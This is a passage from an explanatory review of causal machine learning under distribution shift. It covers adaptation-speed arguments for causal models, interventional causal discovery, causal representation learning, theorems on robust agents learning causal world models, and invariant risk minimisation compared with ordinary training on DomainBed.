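These experiments favoured the method in several ways. Five hundred episodes means 500 separate changes to the same pair of variables, which few real systems would provide. Ton, Sejdinovic and Fukumizu (2021), in *Meta Learning for Causal Direction*, point out that the method also needed about 3,000 training examples for a single mechanism and assumed that the changes came from a known family of distributions. Most importantly, every change was to the cause, a case Bengio and colleagues had chosen to make the contrast stronger. They noted that the advantage would be smaller if the change affected P(B | A) instead.

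### When the wrong model adapts faster

Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, examined the argument more rigorously, with Bengio among the co-authors. They noticed that the parameter count didn't justify its conclusion. Standard guarantees for training by gradient descent generally don't depend on how many parameters have to change. What matters is how far the parameters have to move. For the models in question, the guarantee after T new examples is

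expected error ≤ (d²/c + 4c) / (2√T),

where the error measures how far the model's distribution is from the new one, c sets the step size, and d is the distance between the starting parameters and the ones that fit the new distribution. With T and c fixed, the bounds for the two models differ only in d². A lower bound doesn't prove that a model learns faster, so Le Priol and colleagues checked with simulations. Models that started closer to their targets did tend to adapt faster, though the correlation was loose in some settings.

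For a variable with two values, the relevant distance is measured in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). When the chance of rain rises from 0.3 to 0.7, its log-odds rise by 1.69. The log-odds of rain given an open umbrella and given a closed one also rise by 1.69 each, because under Bayes's rule each observation adds a fixed amount to the prior log-odds of rain. In the umbrella-first model, the log-odds of an open umbrella must also rise by 1.33. The squared changes add up to 2.9 for the rain-first model and 7.5 for the umbrella-first model.

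Le Priol and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. If each variable has K values and the cause changes, the reversed model's squared distance is at least K times the causal model's. The 2019 intuition was therefore right for the kind of change tested in the 2019 experiments.

The result is different when the *effect* changes. Suppose the town orders residents to keep their umbrellas open whatever the weather, and the resident obeys on 99% of days. In the rain-first model, both chances of an open umbrella have to change to 0.99, and the squared distance is 51.9. In the umbrella-first model, the chance of an open umbrella changes to 0.99 and both chances of rain return to 0.3, since the umbrella is no longer evidence about the weather. The squared distance is 37.3. The umbrella-first model, which is wrong, therefore starts closer to its new values than the rain-first model does, even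 though it has to change three numbers instead of two.

The reason is that the rain-first model has to learn twice that the umbrella is now open, once from rainy days and once from dry days, while the umbrella-first model learns it once from every day's data. If the cause can take K values, the causal model has to learn the fact K times. The difference is clearest when the effect was already unrelated to the supposed cause before the change, because the reversed model then has only one distribution to update, while the causal model has K copies of it.

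This doesn't happen with every change to the effect. By the same calculation, the rain-first model would start closer if the order left the umbrella open on between about 43% and 83% of days. In general, the causal model has the advantage only if the effect's new distribution falls within a region whose size depends on the original data.

### How the artificial data helped

In the 2019 data, that region was small, so a random change to the effect usually fell outside it. The data also had a flaw that made the problem easier than it looked. Bengio and colleagues had drawn the probabilities for A at random, and likewise the probabilities for B given each value of A. The overall distribution of B is then an average of many random distributions, which tends to be nearly even. Anyone who knew how the data had been generated could guess that the variable with the more even distribution was the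 effect. Le Priol and colleagues found that, with 10 values per variable, this rule used no change in distribution and was wrong less than once in 1,000 times.

The 2019 method didn't use this rule. But to see whether the advantage of the causal model depended on the asymmetry, Le Priol and colleagues also generated data in which the cause and the effect look alike. They gave each variable 20 values and compared the two models after different kinds of change:

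| What changed | Data generated as in 2019 | Symmetric data |
|---|---|---|
| The cause | Causal model clearly faster | Causal model slightly faster |
| The effect, now independent of the cause | Reversed model faster | No consistent winner |
| The effect's response to one value of the cause | No clear advantage for the causal model | Causal model slightly faster |
| Average of five changes to the cause and five to the effect | Causal model faster | No consistent winner |

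The third row is especially hard to reconcile with the parameter-counting argument. A change in how the effect responds to just one value of the cause is about as small as a change can be. The causal model has only one distribution to update, so the argument predicts an advantage of roughly K, which is 20 here. But the distances that Le Priol and colleagues calculated were on a similar scale for both models, and the simulations showed little or no advantage.

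The average in the last row matters because the 2019 method combines evidence from many episodes, so it can find the right direction despite some misleading changes if the helpful ones outweigh them. On the symmetric data they didn't, because changes to the effect caused errors in both models large enough to mask the signal from changes to the cause.

Le Priol and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis "does not hold in every situations", and asked whether it would be useful in any practical cases. Their analysis covers only two variables and simple distributions, but a single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. The result also weakens one of Bengio's reasons for wanting causal structure in networks. An engineer who only cares about recovering quickly from a change may sometimes do better with the wrong causal model. That model would still mispredict the effects of untried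 interventions, for example by predicting that closing umbrellas will stop the rain.

### Looking for what stays the same

This analysis does not refute the small-change hypothesis, since each simulated change altered only one mechanism, as the hypothesis requires. But it did not follow that a model with fewer changed mechanisms would adapt faster.

A program can use the hypothesis without measuring speed, by checking which relationships still hold after the change. *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations* (Li, Hestness and colleagues, 2024) trains one model to predict B from A and another to predict A from B, then measures how much each model's loss increases on the new distribution without further training. In the rain example, the average loss from predicting the umbrella from the weather stays at 0.33 when the climate changes. The loss from predicting the weather from the umbrella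 rises from 0.29 to 0.42, so the method correctly infers that rain is the cause.

On the 2019 task with 10 values per variable, Li and colleagues' method reached 100% accuracy after 3 rounds, while the adaptation method took 33. Their method was about 9 times faster on the rotation task. They also constructed a case in which the cause had a complicated distribution that was hard to relearn. The adaptation method chose the wrong direction, even though only the cause had changed, and their method was more reliable.

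However, their method assumes that P(B | A) stays the same. If the town orders people to open their umbrellas, that assumption is false and the comparison can give the wrong answer. Their score can also be wrong when the change makes one variable much less predictable than the other, though they found that it always gave the correct causal direction on the tasks they tested. To handle changes to either variable, a method has to work out which one changed.

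### Larger graphs and unknown interventions

The 2019 method also had to work for more than two variables. Ten variables can form about four quintillion causal graphs, even without counting those with loops, so a program can't train a separate model for each. In an appendix to the January paper, Bengio and colleagues suggested storing a separate probability for each possible arrow, which takes only 90 numbers for ten variables.

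Ke, Bilaniuk and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Neural Causal Models from Unknown Interventions*, developed this idea, again with Bengio as a co-author. They were blunt about the earlier method, writing that it "cannot scale beyond trivial graphs". Their own method has one small neural network for each variable, which predicts that variable from its supposed causes. It repeats three phases:

1. It draws random graphs according to its current beliefs about the arrows, and trains the networks on ordinary data. Each network receives only the variables that the graph treats as causes.
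2. Something outside the program's control changes one variable's mechanism, without revealing which. The program guesses that it is the variable whose predictions have got worst. It then scores a new set of random graphs by how well they predict the *other* variables in the changed data. After the scoring, the changed mechanism returns to normal.
3. It strengthens its belief in the arrows that appear in high-scoring graphs and weakens its belief in the others.

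The program also applies small penalties for having many arrows and for arrows that run both ways between two variables.

Leaving out the changed variable avoids the problem that Le Priol and colleagues later found. If an order changes how many umbrellas are open, the program scores the models only on how well they predict rain. The rain-first model still has the right chance of rain, while the umbrella-first model wrongly predicts rain from the open umbrellas. If the climate changes instead, the program scores the models only on umbrellas. The rain-first model still predicts them correctly from the weather, while the umbrella-first model predicts the old share of open umbrellas. The rain-first model, which is the causal one, does better in both cases as long as the program correctly guesses which variable changed.

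The program scores the networks without first training them on the changed data, so this method doesn't measure adaptation speed. Within a year of the January paper, Bengio and his colleagues were using changes in distribution to find causes without assuming that the causal model adapts fastest.

Ke and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems of 3 to 13 variables, and it recovered most of the graphs perfectly. Among the larger graphs on which they compared it with other methods, it made errors on two. It made 7 errors on a graph with 13 variables and every possible arrow, where the best of the other methods made 16, and 6 on a published network of 11 proteins, where the best of the others made 17. They also gave the method parts of two published networks, with 37 and 48 variables. It found 37 of the 40 missing arrows in the first and 45 of the 50 in the second.

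The program became less accurate at guessing which variable had changed as the number of variables grew. It was right 95% of the time with 3 variables, 85% with 5 and 71% with 8. These guesses were still far better than chance, and on a 7-variable graph the method learned nearly as well as when it was told which variable had changed.

In a small experiment, Ke and colleagues directly tested whether causal structure improves generalisation. They compared their trained model with one in which every variable could depend on every other. They changed one variable in a way that had not occurred in either model's training, identified that variable in the input to both models, and had them predict the rest. The causal model did better on all four of the three-variable graphs they tried. On a simple chain, for example, its average log-likelihood was −0.38, compared with −0.46 for the other model.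 This supports Bengio's view that a network with the right structure handles unfamiliar changes better, but only on tiny simulated systems that satisfied the method's assumptions, including that every variable could be observed and that each intervention acted on only one.

### From thirteen variables to thousands

Ke and colleagues had no proof that a program could always find the right graph without being told which variables had changed. *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data* (2020) supplied an identifiability theorem for this case, which proves that enough data would determine the answer under stated conditions. One condition is that the program is told which dataset involved no intervention. The score in the theorem is higher for graphs that fit the data better, minus a penalty for each arrow and for each variable that an intervention is assumed to have changed. The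 second penalty expresses the small-change hypothesis mathematically, since it favours explanations with fewer altered mechanisms.

Later methods handle far more variables, mostly when the program is told what each intervention changed. *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (Lippe, Cohen and Gavves, 2021) also chooses the graph that best predicts the data after an intervention. Its method averaged less than one error on graphs with 1,000 variables, in under nine hours of computing. The proof that the method finds the correct graph requires a separate intervention on every variable, but the method also worked in practice with fewer.

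*PACER* (Viñas Torné, Fàbregas Salazar and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of search to thousands of variables, including in data from experiments that switch individual genes on or off. It is up to 100 times faster than some earlier methods because it searches only graphs without loops. It still assumes that no unmeasured variable influences two of the measured ones, which is a strong assumption for a living cell. If several graphs fit the interventions equally well, it returns only one.

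When the program doesn't know what each intervention changed, the tests on real data are smaller. *SCOUT* (2026) reports one with 61 genes, using measurements from about 218,000 melanoma cells. The test measures how well the model predicts held-out data, which is weaker evidence than recovering a known graph. A human cell has more than 20,000 genes. *Amortized Bayesian Causal Discovery of Extended Factor Graphs* (2026) describes existing methods as inadequate for data on that scale, particularly when the intervention is a drug with unknown targets.

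Biology also shows how the small-change hypothesis can fail. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) notes that gene editing can affect genes other than the intended one, and that chemicals can directly alter mechanisms beyond their targets. Several methods now allow for this by estimating which variables each intervention changed, but they have fewer fixed mechanisms to learn from when more change at once.

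## Learning causal variables from raw observations

People had already chosen the variables for the programs in the last section, such as rain and umbrellas, or the activity of each gene. A camera instead supplies millions of pixel values, and no single pixel causes anything interesting. Causal representation learning tries to recover the causal variables, and the graph between them, from such raw data. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) contrasts it with causal discovery, which starts from known variables and looks for the graph, and with causal reasoning, which starts from a graph and predicts the effect of an intervention.

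Bengio's proposals depend on learning causal variables from raw observations. When only one or two mechanisms change, a network can benefit from this only if it represents the variables that those mechanisms connect. In his 2019 experiment with an encoder, the encoder had to learn only one angle.

### From pixels to causes

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, set out the research programme, with Bengio among the co-authors. They assume that a few hidden causal variables, S₁ to Sₙ, produce each observation X through a mixing function G:

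X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ).

For a photograph, the hidden variables might be the positions of the objects and the brightness of the lamp, and G would be everything that optics and the camera do to turn them into pixels. The learner receives only the pixels, X, and has to find an encoder that undoes G without knowing G or observing the variables.

Schölkopf and colleagues call the small-change hypothesis sparse mechanism shift. Like Bengio, who gives the example of closed eyes, they stress that it can hold for the right variables and fail badly for pixels. In their example, a finger moves and a cube falls, which changes many pixels even though the only outside intervention is on the finger's position.

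One proposed network has three parts. An encoder compresses an image to a few numbers, a middle part computes each causal variable from its direct causes, and a decoder redraws the image from those variables. Training reduces the difference between the redrawn image and the original. If the middle part matched the world's mechanisms, an engineer could retrain only the piece for a mechanism that had changed.

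Schölkopf and colleagues wrote that researchers had not agreed on which aspects of data reveal causal relations, and often had no algorithms that worked at scale even in cases they understood. It is also unclear how finely to divide the world into variables. A car can be one variable or thousands, depending on whether you want to cross the road or repair the engine. Schölkopf and colleagues accepted that recovering every hidden variable may often be unreasonable, and that a network might be trained to recover only the ones that matter to its tasks.

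### Why one distribution can't settle the answer

A network can redraw every image perfectly and still have the wrong variables. Suppose the images show a cup and a ball on a table. Let a be the cup's distance to the right of the centre and b the ball's, and suppose that a and b vary independently, each following a standard normal distribution. Now define two other variables by rotating these by 45 degrees:

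u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (b − a)/√2.

Here u measures how far to the right the pair sits, and v measures how far apart the two objects are. The probability of a pair of positions depends only on a² + b², which equals u² + v², so u and v are also independent standard normal variables. A program that draws a scene from u and v can produce the same images, with the same frequencies, as one that draws it from a and b, so more images can't help a learner choose between the two programs.

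*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this problem extends beyond the normal distribution. For any two or more independent continuous variables, there are infinitely many other sets of variables that have the same distribution but in which each variable depends on every true one. A learner given only the images can't tell which set is the true one, however much data it has. The theorem covers independent variables, and Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent ones.

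Like the no-free-lunch theorem, this theorem applies to arbitrary data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data has structure the theorem ignores, which might lead some networks to settle on the true variables. Locatello and colleagues looked for this effect by training more than 12,000 networks. They used six methods that favour independent variables, on seven image datasets, with 50 random starting points for each combination of method, setting and dataset. The starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the team found no way to identify the good networks without access to the true variables.

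They also found no evidence that networks with better-separated variables needed fewer examples to learn a further task. This counts slightly against Bengio's view that networks with the right variables would need fewer examples. But he expected this benefit after a change in distribution, so a fairer test would include one.

### What breaks the tie

Suppose someone starts putting the cup one unit further to the right. The average of a rises by 1 and the average of b stays the same. The same change raises the average of u by 0.71 and lowers that of v by 0.71. A learner that assumes changes are small will prefer a and b to u and v, because then only one variable has changed. Pooling the images from before and after the change would discard this evidence, which is Bengio's argument against shuffling in its simplest form.

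The choice still depends on which changes the learner observes. If people usually slide a tray that holds both objects, u changes and v doesn't, so the same assumption favours u and v. Schölkopf and colleagues argue more generally that the available interventions and shifts determine which variables a learner can extract. There may be no single correct set of variables.

Causal variables can be learned without a record of what each intervention changed. Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* that, under assumptions they describe as mild, pairs of images from before and after a random, unknown intervention are enough to identify the variables and the causal graph. Their method did this reliably on simple images, including simulated images of a robot handling objects. Other methods use the order of events in a video, or several sensors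 that respond to some of the same hidden variables.

A theorem of this kind is only as useful as its assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, describe one that Buchholz and colleagues proved in 2023. It assumes that:

- each hidden variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus normally distributed noise;
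- the mixing function can be a complicated curve, but it adds no randomness of its own, and different hidden states give different images;
- for every hidden variable, the learner has a dataset in which an intervention changed that variable's mechanism and no other.

With unlimited data, the learner can then recover all the variables and the graph between them. It can't determine the variables' names, order or units, but this is harmless. The last assumption is hard to meet, because a scene with 50 hidden variables would need 50 separate interventions, each on a single variable.

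### Does robustness require causal knowledge?

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, claim that an agent must have learned a causal model to cope with a wide enough range of shifts. This is much stronger than the argument so far, that causal variables would help a network adapt. Richens and Everitt measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is the average score of the best possible decisions minus the average score of the agent's own.

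The proof shows how to infer a causal model from an agent's decisions. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to give everyone on a ward an antibiotic, without examining anyone. Giving the drug scores 3 points for each infected patient and loses 1 point for each healthy one, while withholding it scores 0. An observer knows these scores and wants to find p, the chance of infection on a ward where everyone has had a preventive treatment. The average score for giving the antibiotic there is 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1. If the doctor withholds it, the observer learns only that p is less than a quarter.

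The observer therefore asks about a mixture. With probability q, everyone on the ward has had the preventive treatment, and otherwise everyone is infected. Giving the antibiotic now scores

q(4p − 1) + 3(1 − q)

on average. The doctor gives it when q is near 0 and withholds it when q is near 1. Suppose the switch comes at q = 5/6. The two choices must be equally good at that point, so the expression equals zero, and p must be 0.1. Now suppose the doctor gives the antibiotic on a ward where nobody has had the treatment. The observer can mix that ward with one where everyone is healthy, and a switch at q = 5/8 would mean that the chance of infection there is 0.4. Since the two chances differ, the observer can conclude that the treatment affects infection. The doctor never mentioned a probability or a cause, but the pattern of decisions contained both.

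Richens and Everitt prove that questions like these can recover the graph and probabilities for every variable that affects the score. If the agent's decisions are good but not perfect, the observer recovers an approximate model, which may miss weak causal links. When the regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it. They also prove the converse, that anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions after any of these shifts.

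The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The agent copes with every mixture of "local" interventions on every relevant variable. A local intervention alters a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant to it.
- The agent knows which intervention has occurred.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment, or the agent could succeed by always doing the same thing.
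- The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment variables that determine its score. This is true of a classifier but not of a robot.

Even then, the theorem covers "almost all" environments, because in a few finely balanced ones a variable can change without affecting any decision.

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes the last assumption, extending the result to agents that change their surroundings, such as factory robots. A post on the forum LessWrong, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects to the assumption that the agent knows which intervention has occurred, since a real agent has to work that out through its senses. An author of the summarised paper replied in a comment that this makes the agent's job harder, so an agent that managed it would still need the causal knowledge.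 The reply is sound, because such an agent could also do well when told what had changed, by ignoring the information.

The post's other objection, that the theorem is only about behaviour, is harder to answer. An observer who can reconstruct a causal model from an agent's decisions hasn't shown that the agent uses such a model internally, and the reconstruction depends on which variables the observer chooses to ask about. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that engineers should build in causal graphs or modules. It applies to any agent, whatever its design and training, so an ordinary transformer that met its conditions would count as having learned a causal model. Richens and Everitt suggest that training across many environments gives a network an incentive to learn one.

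Such training can work only if the data contains enough information. A classifier needs information about whether a disease causes the appearance of a scan or the reverse if it must handle changes in both how common the disease is and what the scans look like. Scans and diagnoses from a single distribution generally can't provide this, as with the rain and umbrella models. So no amount of such data guarantees robustness to both changes without a further assumption, which supports Bengio's doubt about relying on larger datasets alone. This argument applies much less to web data, which comes from many distributions and includes written accounts of what causes what.

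The argument's weakest point is how much robustness it requires, since probably no person or machine makes good decisions after every possible intervention on everything relevant. CLIP's success with sketches, for instance, is far from meeting the conditions. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to have learned some causal knowledge, but less of it, and they give no formula for how much. A network may handle a hospital's three kinds of scanner without any causal model of disease.

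### New goals and new environments

A related theorem shows why skill at many tasks isn't enough. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that pursue many different goals in an environment whose rules stay the same. Each goal can be a sequence of up to n smaller goals, and the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer can estimate it from the agent's choices with an error of at most

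√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an agent within 4% of the best possible performance, the observer can estimate a probability of 0.5 to within about 0.36 when n is 5, and about 0.10 when n is 50. An agent that plans further ahead must therefore have learned more about its world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, although the observer gets a less accurate model from the partly random agents.

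The knowledge an agent needs to adapt to new goals is predictive but not fully causal. Suppose two things always change within the same time step, such as a lamp coming on and a room getting brighter. An agent can plan well if it knows how likely each combination is after each action, even if it doesn't know which change causes the other. It needs to know the direction of causation once someone covers the lamp. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. A model's ability to take on many new tasks is therefore weak evidence that it could cope with the kind of change Bengio described.

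### The light tunnel

Researchers mostly test methods for recovering causal variables on artificial data that satisfies the methods' assumptions. Gamella and colleagues wanted a real system that was simple enough for any general method to handle. They used a light tunnel, a long box with a coloured lamp at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarising filters between them. The hidden causes are the five settings that control the tunnel: the brightness of the red, green and blue light, and the angles of the two filters. The images and sensor readings are the raw data.

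The physics is well understood. The filters dim the light by a factor that depends on the square of the cosine of the angle between them, and reflections from their frames show the position of each. Gamella and colleagues confirmed that an ordinary network, trained with the right answers, could reliably read all five settings from an image. The information was therefore there to find. They also built a simulator that produced similar images from the same settings without any noise, and tested one method from each of three families on both kinds of data:

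| Method | Extra information it uses | Simulated data | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | A separate intervention on each setting | Correlation 0.891; 2.0 graph errors | Correlation 0.285; 7.6 graph errors |
| Multiview | Several sensors that share some causes | Similar to real data | Recovers the colours but not the filter angles |
| CITRIS | A time sequence, with a record of which setting someone changed | Match to true settings 0.120 | Match to true settings 0.092 |

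The correlation measures how closely the recovered variables track the true settings, with 1 as a perfect score. The match for CITRIS also has a maximum of 1. Graph errors count the differences between the recovered arrows and the true ones.

Buchholz and colleagues' theorem supports the contrastive method. Gamella and colleagues gave the method 60,000 images and chose the settings to fit the theorem's assumptions about causes and interventions. It did fairly well on the simulated images. On the real ones, it failed to recover the settings and produced a very different graph in each of five runs. The main difference was noise. The lamp flickers and the camera's sensor makes small random errors, but the method assumes that the same settings always give the same image. Gamella and colleagues suspect that the noise hides the interventions the method needs to detect.

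The other two methods also failed on simulated data, so noise doesn't explain their failures. The multiview method couldn't find a filter's angle in the images even when its other sensor measured that angle almost perfectly. CITRIS failed even though it was the only method with a record of each intervention, and Gamella and colleagues could not find out why. They had omitted one step of its original procedure, which uses the true settings to choose among trained networks, because nobody would have those settings in practice.

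Gamella and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only three methods, chosen partly because the code was available. They searched widely for better settings and consulted the developers of two of the methods, but couldn't rule out that a different network design or more data would have made the multiview method or CITRIS work. The test also covers only the step from causes to images, since they had chosen the causal links between the settings themselves. Failure on such a simple system is informative, although a method that succeeded on it might still fail on harder ones. After discussions with Locatello and others, they corrected a statement about the multiview method's score and clarified that different settings do produce different images.

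The results weaken the case for causal representation learning as a practical remedy for distribution shift, because a method that fails when a lamp flickers is not robust to changes in conditions. They don't refute the theorems, which concern unlimited data that satisfies their assumptions.

### Harder scenes and newer methods

Real data with known causes is rare, and without it researchers often cannot tell whether a method that improves accuracy on a task has found the causes or only useful correlations. In *CausalVerse*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) simulated 24 realistic scenes, including people in rooms, colliding objects, robots at work and traffic, with between 3 and more than 100 causal variables each. Because a program generates every scene, they know the true causal graph and can adjust the data to fit or violate a method's assumptions. They found that existing methods remain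 difficult to apply, especially to visually complex scenes, despite progress in theory.

Some newer work aims for better predictions instead of full recovery of the causal variables. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) observe that different causal graphs call for different features. If a disease causes the symptoms, a method designed for the opposite direction may throw away useful evidence. Their method considers three possible graphs and gives most weight to the one whose requirements it can meet while still predicting well. They report the best accuracy so far on three standard collections of images from different domains, including one of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The features only have to be useful for predicting the label, so the result doesn't show that the network found the hidden variables. It may not show much about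 how the method handles misleading cues either, because Salaudeen and colleagues argue that those cues still help prediction on the test data in most popular benchmarks of this kind.

In robotics, *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) describes an agent that chooses its own interventions. It assumes that the causal graph can change with the situation, as when a door responds to a push only if someone has unlocked it. The agent looks for the hidden conditions that change the graph, and acts to test which causal links hold under each. The agent generalised well to unfamiliar situations in a task with a robot arm. It has an advantage over the methods in the light tunnel because it can keep creating the interventions it needs. The large gene experiments have a different advantage, since biologists can switch off one gene at a time and measure the activity of the others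 directly, so their programs don't have to find the variables.

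## Predicting only from relationships that stay stable

An engineer who wants to predict one thing, such as a diagnosis, may not need all the hidden causes or the graph between them. It might be enough to use only features with an invariant relationship to the diagnosis, meaning one that is the same in every hospital. To find these features, a program has to keep the data from different domains (here, hospitals) apart, as Bottou and Bengio recommended, and compare them. This can work perfectly on artificial data, but on real data, carefully tuned ordinary training has usually done at least as well.

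### Smoke, lungs and coughs

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, explain the idea with three variables, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. For example, X₁ could be a patient's exposure to smoke, Y the damage to the patient's lungs and X₂ the amount of coughing. The rules are:

- X₁ = noise with variance v
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance v
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

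The value of v differs between hospitals, and the task is to predict the damage, Y. Linear regression multiplies each variable by the number that gives the smallest average squared error. For X₁ alone, that number is 1 at every hospital. For X₂ alone, it is 2v/(2v + 1), because Y has variance 2v and X₂ has variance 2v + 1.

| Predict lung damage from | Multiplier when v = 1 | Multiplier when v = 10 |
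|---|---|---|
| Smoke alone | 1 | 1 |
| Coughing alone | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.50 for smoke, 0.50 for coughing | 0.09 for smoke, 0.91 for coughing |

The rule for smoke alone works at any of these hospitals, while any rule that uses coughing has to change with v.

However, ignoring the cough makes predictions much worse as long as nothing changes. When v is 10, the average squared error is 10 for smoke alone and 0.91 for smoke and coughing together. If a new hospital gives every patient a medicine that leaves only random coughing, unrelated to lung damage, the error of the combined rule rises to about 19, while the error for smoke alone stays at 10.

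### Invariant risk minimisation

Older methods looked for stable relationships by testing every possible set of measured variables. The number of sets doubles with each extra variable, and no set of individual pixels would be meaningful anyway. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a network to learn the stable features for itself. They split the predictor into two parts, Φ, which turns the input into features, and w, which turns the features into a prediction. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) means choosing Φ and w to

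minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), where w must be the best possible choice for Φ in every training domain e.

Here Rₑ is the average loss in domain e. Φ meets the condition if it keeps only smoke, because multiplying by 1 is best at every hospital, but not if it keeps only coughing.

This is hard to solve directly, because checking any Φ means finding the best w for it in every domain. The practical version lets Φ make the prediction by itself and adds a penalty:

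minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ].

The slope is zero if making all the predictions slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss in domain e. λ sets the penalty's weight, and when λ is 0 the method is just ERM.

Suppose one hospital has v = 10 and another has v = 20, and a program predicts lung damage from coughing alone. The best multiplier on the pooled data is 0.968, which gives slopes of 0.62 at the first hospital and −0.62 at the second. Ordinary training adds the slopes, gets zero, and stops there. IRM squares each slope before adding, so they can't cancel, and the resulting penalty pushes the program away from relying on coughing. Predicting from smoke gives a slope of zero at both hospitals, so it incurs no penalty.

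### Red and green digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST, a version of a standard collection of handwritten digits. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes the set-up. The network must classify each digit as below 5 or not, but the experimenters flip 25% of the labels at random, so even a network that identifies every digit correctly would match only 75% of them. They also colour each digit red or green, with each colour corresponding to one label. Colour matches the label in 80% of the images in one training domain and 90% in the other, each with 30,000 images, but in only 10% of the 10,000 test images.

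Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape in training but is usually wrong in the test. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, calculated what each method would learn from unlimited data if every image contained only its shape and colour. ERM follows colour whenever the two disagree, and gets 10% of the test cases right. IRM follows shape and gets 75% right, the most that shape allows. In this case, the practical version of IRM finds the same solution as the exact version.

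The example shows that a program can learn to ignore a misleading cue without anyone telling it which cue is misleading, because the cue's reliability differs between the training domains. But the test is extreme, since real changes that take a cue from 90% reliable to 10% are probably rare.

### When invariance fails in theory

A small change to the numbers makes the practical version worse than ordinary training (ERM). Kamath and colleagues made shape 90% reliable everywhere, and made colour 80% reliable in one training domain and 75% in the other. When colour dropped to 10% in the test, the average loss was 0.18 for exact IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the practical version. All three gave the same yes-or-no answers, so the extra loss came from misplaced confidence. The practical version is slightly too confident when shape and colour agree and not confident enough when they disagree.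 Within each training domain, these two errors cancel out in the slope that the penalty measures, so they don't increase the penalty. Kamath and colleagues proved that the problem can persist even with infinitely many training domains.

They also found the method extremely fragile when data is limited. Chance differences between samples can make an invariant relationship look slightly different in each domain, so the method may reject it.

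In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed how many training domains IRM needs. In their model, some hidden features relate to the label in the same way in every domain, while "environmental" features relate to it differently across domains. If the observations are a linear mixture of these features, IRM needs more training domains than there are environmental features. With too few, it relies on environmental features, and a predictor that uses only those can have a lower training loss than the best invariant one. If photographs varied in 50 such ways, an engineer would need at least 51 domains, far more than the five hospitals that supplied the tissue slides in WILDS.

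The result for non-linear mixtures is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a predictor exists that almost minimises the penalised objective and behaves almost identically to the invariant one on the training data. In a domain different enough from those in training, it gives the same answers as ERM on almost every example. If the environmental correlations are reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. The objective doesn't rule out this predictor, though the theorem doesn't prove that training will find it. The same results apply to several later variants of IRM.

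The definition of invariance can also exclude useful evidence. Under label shift, for example, pneumonia looks the same at two hospitals but is rarer at one, so the same sign on a scan implies a different probability of pneumonia at each. IRM would penalise a network for using that sign. An engineer could reweight the training data to make pneumonia equally common everywhere, but would first have to realise that the differing rates were the problem.

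### DomainBed and the choice of validation data

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed IRM, also ran the experiment that did most to dampen enthusiasm for it. They built DomainBed, a set of seven image datasets, each with several domains, and used it to compare nine algorithms. These included ERM, IRM and a meta-learning method that trains a model to generalise from some training domains to others. They tested every algorithm on the same networks, with 20 random settings for each test domain. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

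No algorithm consistently beat ERM. On four of the datasets, their version of ERM also had higher average accuracy than the best result they found in earlier papers:

| Images | Best earlier result | ERM in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|
| Digits rotated by different angles | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| Photographs, art, cartoons and sketches | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Objects from four photograph collections | 75.9% | 77.4% |
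| Office and household objects in four styles | 65.5% | 67.5% |

This table makes ERM look better than it is, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz often used a larger network than earlier researchers and varied the training images with random crops, flips and colour changes. The comparison between the nine algorithms is fairer, because all nine had these advantages. It suggests that better networks and more varied images had helped at least as much as the special algorithms.

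Earlier comparisons were also unreliable because of how researchers chose settings such as λ. They normally pick the setting that scores best on validation data, but when the test domain is new, it isn't obvious where that data should come from. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three options:

- **Training domains.** The engineer holds back some examples from every training domain.
- **One domain at a time.** The engineer trains on all but one of the training domains, tests on that one, and repeats this for each.
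- **The test domain.** The engineer uses examples from the new domain itself.

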